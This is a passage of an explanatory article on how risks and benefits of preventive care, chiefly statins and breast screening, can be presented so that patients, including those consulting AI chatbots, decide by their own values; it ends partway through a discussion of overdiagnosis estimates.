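# How an AI should help people weigh preventive treatments when time and attention are short

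## What makes a preventive decision hard to weigh

Preventive medicine offers treatments and tests to people who feel well. A statin, a daily pill that lowers cholesterol, makes a later heart attack less likely. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, can find a cancer before a woman feels a lump. Everyone who accepts such an offer takes on some cost, inconvenience or risk of harm in exchange for a small chance of a large benefit. Whether the exchange is worthwhile often depends on what the person cares about. Doctor and patient usually decide in minutes, and many people now also ask AI chatbots about their health. How a chatbot presents the benefits, harms and uncertainties can affect whether the decision stays the patient's own.

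Patients have more trouble telling whether a preventive treatment helped them than whether a treatment for an illness did. Someone who takes an antibiotic for a bladder infection can tell within days whether they feel better. But if someone takes a statin for ten years and has no heart attack, neither they nor their doctor can know whether the pill prevented one, because most people like them would not have had one anyway. The benefit is that something doesn't happen years later, while the burden starts on the first day. People soon learn from experience if they chose the wrong painkiller, but they learn little that way about a bad choice on prevention, so they have to rely on numbers that come from other people.

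Much of the evidence on helping people weigh prevention comes from screening, which is a test rather than a treatment but involves the same kind of trade-off. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024), a Cochrane review, gathered 209 trials covering 71 different decisions. Seventeen trials dealt with bowel cancer screening, 15 with prostate screening and 12 with breast screening, compared with 22 on treatments for the heart and circulation.

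### The arithmetic of a small benefit

The sums begin with the baseline risk, the chance that the bad outcome happens within a stated time if nothing is done. Take an invented drug against heart attacks, and 100 people whose baseline risk is 4 in 100 over ten years. If all of them take the drug, three have a heart attack instead of four. There are several ways to express that difference:

- Absolute risk reduction = baseline risk − risk with treatment = 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point
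- Relative risk reduction = absolute risk reduction ÷ baseline risk = 1 ÷ 4 = 25%
- Number needed to treat = 1 ÷ absolute risk reduction = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100

All 100 people take the drug for ten years. Of these, 96 would not have had a heart attack without it, three have one anyway, and one avoids one because of the drug.

A newspaper could truthfully print "25% fewer heart attacks" or "one fewer in 100". The first sounds like a good deal more, and it stays the same however rare the heart attacks are:

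| Baseline risk over ten years | Risk with the drug | Relative risk reduction | Absolute risk reduction | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 25% | 0.1 points | 1,000 |
| 4 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 25% | 1 point | 100 |
| 20 in 100 | 15 in 100 | 25% | 5 points | 20 |

People in the top and bottom rows are being offered very different things. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, recommend absolute risks because relative figures tend to make the risk seem larger and patients have trouble understanding the number needed to treat.

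A risk figure also needs to state which group of people it refers to. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient on the antidepressant fluoxetine whose doctor tells her there is a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. She thinks this means trouble in 30% of her own sexual encounters, but the doctor meant that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients on the drug have a problem.

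Even a clearly stated risk of 4 in 100 involves two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can say which four people will have a heart attack, and Trevena and colleagues call this randomness aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the trials are small or disagree, for example, the true figure could be anywhere between 2 and 6. More research can narrow that range, but it won't identify the four people. Bonner and colleagues advise caution about giving patients ranges, because people can find epistemic uncertainty unpleasant and hard to understand, and researchers haven't yet established the best way to convey it. But leaving the range out makes the figure look more certain than it is.

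Screening adds a further complication because tests make mistakes. In an example from Trevena and colleagues, 30 of every 10,000 people have bowel cancer. A test for blood in the stool comes back positive for 15 of them and misses the other 15. It also comes back positive for 300 of the 9,970 people who don't have cancer. So of the 315 people who test positive, only 15, just under 5%, have the disease. This is easy to work out by counting people. The same researchers also wrote the example in percentages, but misprinted the share of people with cancer as .003% instead of 0.3%, which suggests that counts are safer to use. Screening can do harm even when the test is right, through overdiagnosis, the detection of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death.

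### When the numbers do not settle it

Suppose the invented drug also gives two people in 100 lasting muscle pain. Write H for how bad a heart attack would be in one particular person's eyes, M for how bad the muscle pain would be, and B for the nuisance of ten years of daily pills. The drug is worth taking, for that person, if

0.01 × H > 0.02 × M + B

Nobody knows these weights offhand, and no doctor should ask for them in this form, but the inequality shows why the decision is hard. H and M are each multiplied by a small number because few people avoid a heart attack by taking the pills and few get muscle pain from them, while B counts in full because everyone who takes the pills bears the nuisance. Leaving muscle pain aside, anyone who finds ten years of pills more than a hundredth as bad as a heart attack does better, by their own values, to decline. At a baseline risk of 20 in 100,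 the threshold rises to a twentieth, so fewer people would have reason to refuse.

For some decisions, almost any reasonable way of weighing the outcomes leads to the same choice. If a drug cut a risk from 40 in 100 to 10 in 100 and its worst side effect was orange urine, a doctor who simply recommended it would take very little away from the patient. In a values-dependent choice, which researchers also call preference-sensitive, informed people reasonably differ because they weigh the outcomes differently. There may well be a correct option for a particular patient, but it can't be identified from the medical facts alone. *The Meaning of Screening*, an article about tests in pregnancy for missing or extra chromosomes, describes such decisions as having no "correct" medical option, which could mislead readers into thinking that no option is correct for the patient.

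The same drug can be a clear choice for one person and depend on personal values for another, because their baseline risks differ. An adviser, human or machine, who knows neither the person's risk nor what they care about often cannot tell which kind of decision it is, and any confident recommendation they make is partly a guess about the person's values.

### Deciding together, and the aids for it

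Patients seldom know the trial results, and clinicians do not know how much a given patient minds a daily pill. In shared decision-making, the two decide together, using the evidence and what matters to the patient. Clinicians are short of the time this takes, but a decision aid, such as a leaflet, video, card or program, can do part of the work. Stacey and colleagues write that an aid must at a minimum make the decision explicit, provide evidence on the options with their benefits and harms, and help people clarify their values.

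A leaflet that explains cholesterol and urges the reader to take a statin fails most of this definition. The decision needs to be made explicit because a prescription or an appointment letter looks like an instruction, and plenty of people may never notice that they had a choice. The definition in *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* includes the status quo among the options, so doing nothing also needs a description and numbers. For the last element, designers use values clarification, an exercise that helps a person work out how much each outcome matters to them, for instance by rating each one on a scale.

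The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a set of quality criteria from an international group of researchers, set extra requirements for screening aids. In a review for that group, Trevena and colleagues list estimates of the disease with and without screening, of false positives (positive results in people without the disease) and of false negatives (cases the test misses). The aids reviewed in *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, which covered 19 trials, however, gave most of the crucial facts about benefit and harm but typically left out how often the test is wrong.

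It is less certain how much of this a hurried person needs at the start. Bonner and colleagues see strong reasons to make numbers available, because people often misjudge risks by a wide margin without them and say they want them. They are less sure that numbers must always come first. A figure helps only if the reader can get the gist of it, and someone who has never seen a heart-attack risk before can't tell whether 9% is good or bad news. A label such as "high risk" gives the gist at once, but it also includes somebody's opinion. The researchers advise doing the arithmetic for the reader, using the same time span and denominator for every option, and watching for formats that push people toward one choice by accident.

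### How researchers score a decision

There is no direct test of whether someone decided well, so trials of decision aids use proxy measures. The simplest is knowledge, scored out of 100 on a quiz about the options and their effects. To measure the accuracy of risk perception, researchers ask people how likely an outcome is and compare their answers with the evidence. Decisional conflict is a questionnaire score for feeling uninformed, unclear about one's values or unsure what to choose, and lower is better. A choice counts as informed if the person has adequate knowledge and the choice matches their own values or attitudes. A man who understands prostate screening makes an informed choice if he wants the test and has it, or if he doesn't want it and declines.

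Decision aids do well on most of these measures. *The Meaning of Screening* summarises the Cochrane review of 209 trials with over 107,000 participants, which found that aids raised knowledge by 12 points out of 100 and reduced decisional conflict. People with an aid were 1.94 times as likely to perceive the risks accurately (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 2.34). This figure is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% of people to 19% or from 40% to 78%. Aids that included values clarification also made people more likely to choose in line with their values, and the reviewers found no sign of added anxiety or regret.

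Decisional conflict is an imperfect stand-in for the quality of a decision, because a patient who has never heard of a drug's side effects may feel entirely at ease about taking it. People can also understand the evidence better and still choose against their values. Bonner and colleagues cite research in which evaluative labels improved people's understanding of how uncertain an estimate was but led to choices at odds with their values. NZ Doctor, a trade publication for New Zealand physicians, noted in its account of the Cochrane review that evidence remains inadequate on whether people stick with the option they chose, and that no trial measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences.

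That list leaves out the share of people who accept the treatment or turn up for the test, which health services routinely count. When the right choice depends on a person's values, a rise in that share is not a sign of success. Of 100 people offered the invented drug, perhaps 60 would want it if they were well informed. If a leaflet got 90 of the 100 to accept, 30 people would be taking a pill they would have turned down had they understood it. A leaflet that printed "25% fewer heart attacks" and left out the muscle pain might well have that effect.

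Honest information can raise acceptance, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bonner and colleagues cite one study in which giving people numbers increased bowel screening, another in which it had no effect on bowel screening, and a third in which it lowered women's intention to have cervical screening. In the prostate trials, decision aids came with better knowledge and slightly less decisional conflict, but no statistically significant change in who had the test. Judged only by the number of tests, those aids would seem useless. But according to Cochrane's summary for the public, *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the reviewers asked whether people choose the option that reflects what is most important to them. Acceptance rates are still somewhat useful when nearly everyone would say yes based on their own values, because a low rate then suggests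 that people have misunderstood the offer or cannot get to the clinic.

### Who takes health questions to chatbots

Using AI for health information or advice is now common in the United States. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools or chatbots for this purpose at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons.

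Most people who use chatbots for health information want it quickly. In the Pew survey, 28% of all adults use chatbots to get health information quickly, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Neither prevention nor screening was among the survey's eight reasons. The closest figure for preventive decisions comes from an earlier KFF poll (2026), conducted in February and March, in which 19% of adults had used AI in the past year to understand and compare treatment options for their physical health.

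Many preventive decisions come in the second half of life. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49 and only 17% of those aged 65 and over. Many of the people now considering a statin or a screening test are therefore not asking a chatbot about it, but today's forty-year-olds will soon face these decisions.

Among people who use chatbots for health information, 47% call it extremely or very helpful and 48% call it somewhat helpful. But Pew Research Center's *What do Americans want from their health information sources?*, based on an October 2025 survey, found that 23% of these users called the information highly personalized, while 47% said it was not too personalized or not at all. This is a serious shortcoming when a choice depends on the person's values, because general information leaves out both those values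 and the person's baseline risk. Including them requires sharing private details, and only 29% of chatbot health users told Pew in 2026 that they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so.

In the 2025 survey, 75% of adults said medical training was extremely or very important in the people they get health information from, 73% said the same of openness about conflicts of interest, and 72% of being easy to understand. In the June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 63% of adults would like more control over whether AI plays a part in their healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports from the same survey that 60% are uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable. It also reports that people accept AI for many jobs if a human reviews the result. A chatbot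 used at home has no such reviewer unless the user finds one. In the poll from early 2026, KFF found that 58% of those who had asked an AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider.

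## Statins: one benefit told in several numbers

Doctors prescribe statins to millions of people who have never had a heart attack or stroke, to try to prevent a first one. The pills lower LDL cholesterol, which builds up in the walls of the arteries. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) reports that in randomised trials, each drop of 1 mmol/L in LDL cholesterol cut heart attacks and ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery) by about a quarter. The proportional reduction was similar in men and women, in older and younger people, and in those with and without earlier heart disease.

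Take 1,000 people who each have a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and suppose that all of them take a statin that lowers the risk by 25%:

- 900 have no heart attack or stroke, and would not have had one without the pill
- 75 have one despite taking the pill
- 25 avoid one because they took it

The number needed to treat is 1,000 ÷ 25 = 40. The pill makes no difference to whether the other 975 people have a heart attack or stroke in those ten years.

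If 1,000 people with a baseline risk of 4% take the pill, 960 would have stayed well anyway, 30 still have a heart attack or stroke, and 10 avoid one because of the pill. The number needed to treat is therefore 100. The relative reduction is 25% in both groups, but people in the first group are two and a half times as likely to benefit.

The 25% reduction depends on the dose. The latest US cholesterol guideline, *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026), assumes a 35% reduction from a moderate-intensity statin and 45% from a high-intensity one, which at least halves LDL cholesterol. With a 45% reduction, 45 of the 1,000 people at 10% risk avoid a heart attack or stroke, and the number needed to treat falls to 22.

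### Side effects out of the same 1,000

Many people worry that statins cause muscle pain. Reith and colleagues pooled the individual records of 123,940 people from 19 double-blind trials of a statin against a placebo. Over a median of about four years, 27.1% of the statin group reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of the placebo group. The statin caused about 11 extra reports per 1,000 people in the first year, mostly of mild pain, and no significant excess after that. Of the people on a statin who reported muscle trouble in the first year, only about one in 15 had it because of the drug. Telling a patient that more than a quarter of statin users get muscle pain, without giving the placebo figure, would be accurate but badly misleading. Serious muscle damage is far rarer, at roughly one extra case per 1,000 people over ten years.

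Statins also raise blood sugar slightly, which pushes some people past the threshold for a diabetes diagnosis. Reith, Preiss and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of statin therapy on diagnoses of new-onset diabetes and worsening glycaemia*, found an excess of 0.12 percentage points a year in new diagnoses on low or moderate doses (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.20). If that rate held for ten years, there would be 12 extra diagnoses per 1,000 people. About 62% of new cases arose in the quarter of people whose blood sugar was highest at the start, so the risk for someone with normal blood sugar is much lower than the average.

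The extra diabetes risk from high doses is harder to estimate. The high-dose trials found an excess of 1.27 percentage points a year in new diabetes, or 127 cases per 1,000 people over ten years at a constant rate. But 72% of the participants without diabetes in those trials had at least one follow-up test of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, compared with 3% in the trials of lower doses. More testing detects more diabetes in both groups of a trial and widens the absolute gap between them. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a digital edition of the US guideline, gives the panel's assumption for high doses as one extra case per 33 people over ten years, or about 30 per 1,000.

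For a low or moderate dose with a 25% risk reduction, the figures look like this:

| Of 1,000 people who take a statin for ten years | Baseline risk 10% | Baseline risk 4% |
|---|---|---|
| No heart attack or stroke either way | 900 | 960 |
| Heart attack or stroke despite the statin | 75 | 30 |
| Avoid a heart attack or stroke | 25 | 10 |
| Extra people with muscle symptoms, in the first year | about 11 | about 11 |
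| Extra people with a diabetes diagnosis | about 12 | about 12 |

In the right-hand column, the statin prevents slightly fewer heart attacks and strokes than the number of diabetes diagnoses it leads to. Whether it is still worth taking depends on how much worse a heart attack or stroke is than a diagnosis of diabetes, which is a question about values.

The guideline panel had to answer that question in order to set a threshold for treatment. It looked for the baseline risk at which a statin prevents as many heart attacks and strokes as it causes cases of diabetes. For a moderate dose, the panel assumed a 35% reduction and one extra case of diabetes per 100 people, so the break-even risk r is given by

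0.35 × r = 0.01, which makes r about 3%

The same calculation for a high dose gives about 7%. It counts one case of diabetes as equal to one heart attack or stroke, although Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not equally severe. It also leaves out the nuisance of taking a pill every day.

The break-even risk depends on how bad someone considers each outcome. Suppose someone thinks diabetes is a fifth as bad as a heart attack, and ten years of daily pills a hundredth as bad. Their break-even risk is (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.01) ÷ 0.35, or 3.4%. If the pills bother them twice as much, it rises to 6.3%. If they don't mind pills at all, it drops to 0.6%. For this person, the dislike of taking pills matters much more than the diabetes. A doctor or chatbot that discussed only medical side effects would miss this.

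### Which calculator, and over how many years

The baseline risk comes from a calculator, and US doctors got a new one in 2026. The PREVENT equations, based on more than three million adults from recent decades, replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which were based on about 25,000 people, some born before 1930. For the same person, PREVENT usually gives a risk 40% to 50% lower. Someone at 10% on the old calculator is at about 5% or 6% on the new one, so if a statin reduces risk by 25%, 12 to 15 of 1,000 such people benefit, rather than 25. A chatbot that still used the old equations would estimate a benefit nearly twice as large as one that used PREVENT.

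Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, checked both calculators against what happened to 6,098 Americans over a median of ten years. In each of the four risk categories, only 50% to 64% as many heart attacks and strokes occurred as the old equations predicted. For PREVENT, the figure was between 81% and 115%. Yet the two were equally good at ranking people from lower to higher risk. A doctor could use the old calculator to judge which of two patients was in more danger, but its percentages were too high to be read as a person's actual chances.

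Because the new estimates are lower, the guideline panel lowered the thresholds too. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, set out the new categories, and the last column here adds what a 25% reduction would mean in each:

| Ten-year risk on PREVENT | Advice | People per 1,000 who avoid a heart attack or stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable for some | Fewer than 8 |
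| 3% to under 5% | Consider a moderate-intensity statin after discussion | About 8 to 12 |
| 5% to under 10% | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity | About 13 to 25 |
| 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin | 25 or more, and more still at the higher dose |

The "some" in the top row include people aged 30 to 59 whose risk over the next thirty years is at least 10%. For example, a hypothetical 45-year-old woman might have a risk of 2% over ten years and 12% over thirty. With a 25% reduction, 5 of 1,000 women like her would benefit within ten years, a number needed to treat of 200. Over thirty years, 30 would benefit, a number needed to treat of 33. The longer view fits the disease better, since arteries take decades to clog, but the burden and harms of treatment also grow. She would take about 11,000 pills, and there would be 36 extra diabetes diagnoses per 1,000 if the yearly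 rate held. The thirty-year benefit is also an extrapolation, because the placebo-controlled trials followed people for a median of little more than four years.

The time horizon and risk threshold a guideline uses change the advice for millions of people. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, cite an earlier projection that the new calculator with the old threshold would have made 14.3 million fewer Americans eligible for statins. They estimate that the full new guideline makes 11.2 million more eligible. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes a second analysis, in which the increase is nearly 25 million and is largest among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised thirty-year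 risk. Many people will therefore be told for the first time to consider a statin, and a ten-year figure will give them a very different impression from a thirty-year one.

A coronary artery calcium scan, which measures hardened deposits in the heart's arteries, can narrow the risk estimate. The guideline recommends it for people at intermediate risk, and some at borderline risk, when the decision remains uncertain. Among people with a PREVENT risk estimate of 3% to 5%, Murphy and colleagues found that 2.4% of those with a calcium score of zero had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 8.4% of those with a score of 100 or more. If a statin reduces risk by 25%, it would prevent a heart attack or stroke over that period for 6 in 1,000 people in the first group and 21 in 1,000 in the second.

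### How the format changes what people think

Researchers have run many experiments presenting the same health numbers in different formats. The Making Numbers Meaningful project collected 1,119 findings on communicating probabilities to lay people, from 316 papers. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 studies on the part most relevant to statins, which is how people respond to a difference between two risks. They scored each finding for credibility from 1 to 10 and graded the evidence by how credible and consistent the findings were.

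They found strong evidence that people think a treatment works better when they see a relative difference than when they see an absolute one, and moderate to strong evidence that relative differences do more to change what people intend to do. "Strong" is a technical grade, which for perceived effectiveness rests on two findings that agree, one of high credibility and one of moderate credibility.

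In the more credible of the two studies, people saw the risk before and after treatment as percentages, and some also saw the relative reduction. Those who saw the relative reduction thought the treatment more effective, although they already had the absolute figures. Clinicians who follow the US guideline's checklist explain risk "in absolute and relative terms", which seems even-handed but still pushes people towards treatment. An AI system should arguably lead with the counts and explain the relative figure if the patient asks about it or has seen it elsewhere.

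Absolute numbers can sway people too. In two studies, people worried less about a side effect when they read that it affected 3 more people in 100, on top of a baseline of 10, than when they read 13 in 100 against 10 in 100. Similarly, "11 more people in 1,000 get muscle pain" may sound milder than the two full rates. Benda and colleagues also found that anecdotes and information about what other people chose raise people's intention to act. A chatbot that mentions that most people in the patient's position take a statin is therefore applying pressure, even if the statement is true. Describing outcomes as gains or losses also affects people, as a later section covers.

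The number needed to treat is a poor choice for patients, though doctors like it because it is a single whole number. Zipkin, Umscheid and Keating (2014) reviewed 91 studies and found that presenting a benefit this way reduced understanding. Absolute risk reductions led to more accurate answers than relative ones and seemed less likely to persuade people to accept a therapy. Most of the studies were small, and the reviewers could not name a single best format.

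Zipkin and colleagues also found that pictures help, especially bar graphs and icon arrays, which are grids of figures coloured to show how many people have each outcome. The picture needs to include the people who are unaffected, so an array for a 10% risk should have 10 coloured figures among 90 white ones. Five findings in the review by Benda and colleagues consistently showed that people see a larger effect when the array includes only the 10. People tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays, but preferring a format doesn't show that they understand it better.

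A grid of 1,000 people works better than a grid of 100. At 10% baseline risk and a 25% reduction, a statin benefits 2.5 people in 100, which the smaller grid would have to round. The larger grid can show all 25 people who benefit, with room for the side effects on the same scale.

In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) compared the project's findings with 35 recommendations that designers of decision aids already follow, taken from the 2021 papers of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards group. None of the findings contradicted the recommendations. Support was strong for using pictures that show the whole group, for keeping the same denominator throughout, and for avoiding relative risks, verbal terms such as "rare", and the "1 in X" format, but weaker for putting numbers in context and for labels such as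 "high risk". Both groups think that ways to convey uncertainty need more research, and the review of risk differences found no studies of them.

Doctors, like patients, vary in numeracy. McCarthy (2025), in *Medicines and society*, cites research in which a significant proportion of newly qualified UK doctors struggled to pick the better of two treatments when they saw the results as relative reductions, absolute reductions and numbers needed to treat. Given the right baseline risk, software can reliably convert between these measures, which is one advantage an AI system could bring to a short appointment.

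### Counting people or counting years

Doctors can also drop the percentages and tell people when a heart attack might come. Adarkwah, Jegan and colleagues (2016), in *Time-to-event versus ten-year-absolute-risk in cardiovascular risk prevention*, tested this in Germany with 32 family doctors and 304 patients. The doctors used a program called arriba, which randomly assigned each patient to one of two displays. The first used 100 smiling and frowning faces to show, for example, that 25 of 100 men with the same profile would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The second was a timeline. For one 62-year-old man, it put the heart attack or stroke at age 70 on average, and showed exercise delaying it to 71.

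The main outcome was how involved patients felt in the decision, and the two groups scored about the same, 81.9 out of 100 with the faces and 83.6 with the timeline. Decisional conflict was also about the same overall. But patients who saw the timeline rated their own risk higher, at 5.2 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.1 for those who saw the faces. This gap was widest among patients aged 45 or under, and in that age group, those who saw the timeline also reported more decisional conflict.

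Adarkwah and colleagues regard the higher perceived risk as an advantage, because a ten-year figure can hide a young smoker's serious lifetime risk. They may be right about some patients, but they did not check whether either group's estimates were accurate, and a more frightening display is better only if people underestimated their risk before. The example timeline could easily mislead, because it gave an age for the man's heart attack or stroke even though, according to another line on the screen, only 35.8% of men like him would ever have one. The evidence on younger patients is also limited, since the study included only about 39 of them.

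### Statin Choice

The best-known attempt to bring these numbers into consultations is Statin Choice, a one-page decision aid for people with diabetes. In *Creating a Conversation*, Montori, Breslin and colleagues (2007) describe how they built it. They first sent observers to diabetes appointments, and the observers saw no clinician present a statin as a choice. Clinicians told patients their cholesterol level and the target, then wrote a prescription. They rarely discussed side effects, cost or the patient's goals unless the patient asked.

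The team first planned an electronic aid, but concluded that people would use it at home and that it would do little to change the conversation with the doctor. They thought many patients would not feel comfortable raising their doubts with an expert on their own. A booklet took too long to use during a visit, so they settled on a single sheet that doctor and patient look at together, with versions for three levels of risk. An AI chatbot used at home is in much the same position as the electronic aid they gave up.

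The designers ask the patient to imagine a room with "100 patients like you" and to look back after ten years, and they avoid the phrase "your risk". Green faces stand for people who were never going to have a heart attack, red for those who have one even with a statin, and yellow for those who avoid one because of it. The designers explain that nobody can tell which colour the patient will be. They left side effects out of this picture because showing both on one grid would suggest that a person who gets muscle aches can't also have, or avoid, a heart attack.

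Montori and colleagues tested the aid against a standard pamphlet in a trial with 98 patients at a specialist clinic. Patients who used the aid understood the risks and the benefit better and were less unsure what to do, and more of them were taking their statin as prescribed three months later. Videotapes showed doctors involving patients more in the decision.

Later trials in ordinary primary care found less benefit from decision aids. *What information is used in treatment decision aids?* (Clifford, Ryan and colleagues, 2017) summarises two of them. In a 2010 trial with 150 patients, those who used the aid had 1.9 times the odds of correctly estimating their risk without a statin (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.8). They were also less likely to worry about the drug's long-term effects. But knowledge test scores and adherence did not differ between the groups, and the improvement in decisional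 conflict could have been due to chance (P = 0.1). In a 2013 trial with 103 patients in rural practices, some used the statin sheet and others used cards about diabetes drugs. The aids led to more discussion of medication and more patient involvement, and patients knew more about their options. But decisional conflict, adherence and the number of people who started medication did not differ.

These trials had only about 100 to 150 patients each, so they could easily miss a modest effect or exaggerate one. Most consistently, they found that patients understood the risk better and took more part in the conversation. The early gain in adherence came from a trial that the aid's designers ran in a specialist clinic, and neither later trial found the same gain.

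### The smallest benefit worth a daily pill

People who understand the numbers still have to decide whether the benefit is large enough for them. One way to find out is to ask, "If 1,000 people like you took a daily pill for ten years, how many would have to avoid a heart attack or stroke for the pills to be worth taking?" The answer is the person's smallest acceptable benefit. Someone who says 15 has reason to take the statin if their baseline risk is 10%, where 25 in 1,000 benefit, and to decline it if their risk is 4%, where 10 in 1,000 do.

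The question has to give the benefit as a number of people, because "a 20% reduction" would mean that 20 people in 1,000 benefit if the baseline risk is 10%, but only 8 if it is 4%. The AI should also ask it after describing the side effects, so that the patient weighs them against the benefit.

Blumenthal and colleagues write that patients' preferences about cholesterol treatment vary, and that this is a reason to hold individual discussions across a broad range of risk. If nearly everyone had similar preferences, a guideline could set one threshold instead. Their checklist doesn't quite fit this reasoning. In it, the clinician recommends a statin as the first-choice drug, then discusses cost and convenience, and only at the end invites the patient to express values and preferences. By then, many patients will have taken the recommendation as the decision.

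Some doctors object that absolute numbers make a worthwhile treatment look trivial, and McCarthy cites evidence that patients are often less likely to accept preventive medicines when they see the benefit in absolute terms. A benefit for 25 people in 1,000 may not impress an individual patient, but among a million people at 10% risk it means 25,000 fewer people have a heart attack or stroke. If a fifth of that million declined treatment because the benefit sounded small, 5,000 more people would have one.

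McCarthy, who writes about overprescribing, sees the lower uptake as useful, and her examples show why the relative figure is inadequate. One woman, aged 53, has a high cholesterol ratio but few other risks, and a statin lowers her ten-year risk by 1 percentage point. Another, aged 55, has a much better cholesterol ratio but smokes heavily and has high blood pressure, and a statin lowers her risk by 10 points. The second woman gains ten times as much, but the relative reduction would make the statin look about equally good for both. Any extra uptake that resulted would include many people with little to gain.

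The trials of Statin Choice offer some reassurance too, because patients saw absolute numbers and none of the three trials reported that fewer of them took statins. But no group saw relative figures for comparison, so the trials don't settle the matter. Where a small number misleads, as it might for a 40-year-old smoker with a low ten-year risk, an adviser can add the thirty-year figure, along with the thirty years of pills and side effects. Some people will still decline a statin that their doctor thinks they should take. If they understand the numbers and don't want a daily pill for a 1-in-40 chance of benefit, a more persuasive number would only get them to take a drug they don't want.

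## Breast screening: presenting a harm whose size is disputed

Large trials have found roughly the same benefit from statins. With breast screening, most researchers agree that mammograms prevent some deaths, but their estimates of the main harm, overdiagnosis, differ severalfold. Anyone advising a woman about screening has to choose which estimate to give her, and that choice can change whether the benefits seem to outweigh the harms.

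### How a real cancer can be a needless diagnosis

Suppose mammograms find breast cancer in Ann, Beth and Carol. Ann is 62 and would have felt a lump at 64 without screening, so the test brought her diagnosis forward by two years, which researchers call the lead time. Beth's tumour grows so slowly that she would not have noticed it until she was 80, but she dies of a stroke at 75. Carol's tumour never grows. Screening gave Beth and Carol a cancer diagnosis they would otherwise never have had. Both probably had surgery, perhaps with radiotherapy or drugs as well, and neither could benefit from the treatment.

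Their doctors could not have known this. *Benefits outweigh potential harms*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, quotes specialists who say that overdiagnosed cancers look the same as others under the microscope, so doctors offer treatment to everyone diagnosed. Hindsight doesn't help much either. If a woman is well 15 years after treatment, screening may have saved her life, she might have done just as well after finding a lump herself, or the tumour may have been harmless. She will probably believe that screening saved her. Many women therefore know someone who credits a mammogram with her survival, but nobody knows a woman who can be sure her treatment was unnecessary.

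A false alarm differs from overdiagnosis because further tests show that the woman has no cancer. *Overdetection in breast cancer screening*, which describes the development of an Australian decision aid, stresses that information for women must distinguish the two, since overdiagnosis (which it calls overdetection) leads to unnecessary treatment. Many women have never heard of overdiagnosis. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites two UK surveys in which 29% and 53% of participants were aware of it. When researchers explained it, some women were surprised or concerned, and others distrusted the researchers' motives.

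### Why researchers get different answers

To count overdiagnosed cancers, researchers need to know how many cancers doctors would have found in the same women without screening. Nobody can observe that, so researchers compare screened women with another group and treat the extra cancers as a sign of overdiagnosis.

Estimates of overdiagnosis depend on how long researchers keep counting cancers. In an invented example, doctors diagnose 40 cancers among 1,000 women during ten years of screening and 30 among 1,000 similar unscreened women, an excess of ten. Screening then stops. Over the next decade, the unscreened group has seven more new cancers than the screened group, because mammograms had already found the equivalent tumours in the screened women. The excess shrinks to three, so a researcher who stopped counting after ten years would have overestimated it more than threefold.

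Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a computer model of Dutch screening, in *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*. They looked only at ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Two years after the last screening round, 27% of these diagnoses appeared to be overdiagnoses. By 20 years, the figure had settled at just under 20%.

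The size of the overdiagnosis figure also depends on the denominator. In the same model, that 20% of diagnoses amounted to only 38 of every 100,000 women screened. When the researchers raised participation from half of women to all women, the overdiagnosed share of diagnoses rose from 16% to 22%, while the number per 100,000 women screened fell from 45 to 34. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (Vratanar and Pohar Perme, 2026) estimates that 33% of the cancers found by screening in Slovenia were overdiagnosed (95% confidence interval 25% to 43%). The same estimate is about 22% of all cancers in women invited to screening, because that total includes cancers found through symptoms.

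Researchers also disagree about which comparison group to trust. Randomised trials compare groups that were alike at the start, but the main ones began decades ago, with older equipment. Population data are more recent and cover far more women, but researchers have to assume what would have happened without screening. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, a Norwegian study, assumed that, apart from overdiagnosis, breast cancer stayed as common as in 1980–1985. If breast cancer became more common for other reasons, that method would count some harmful cancers as overdiagnosed.

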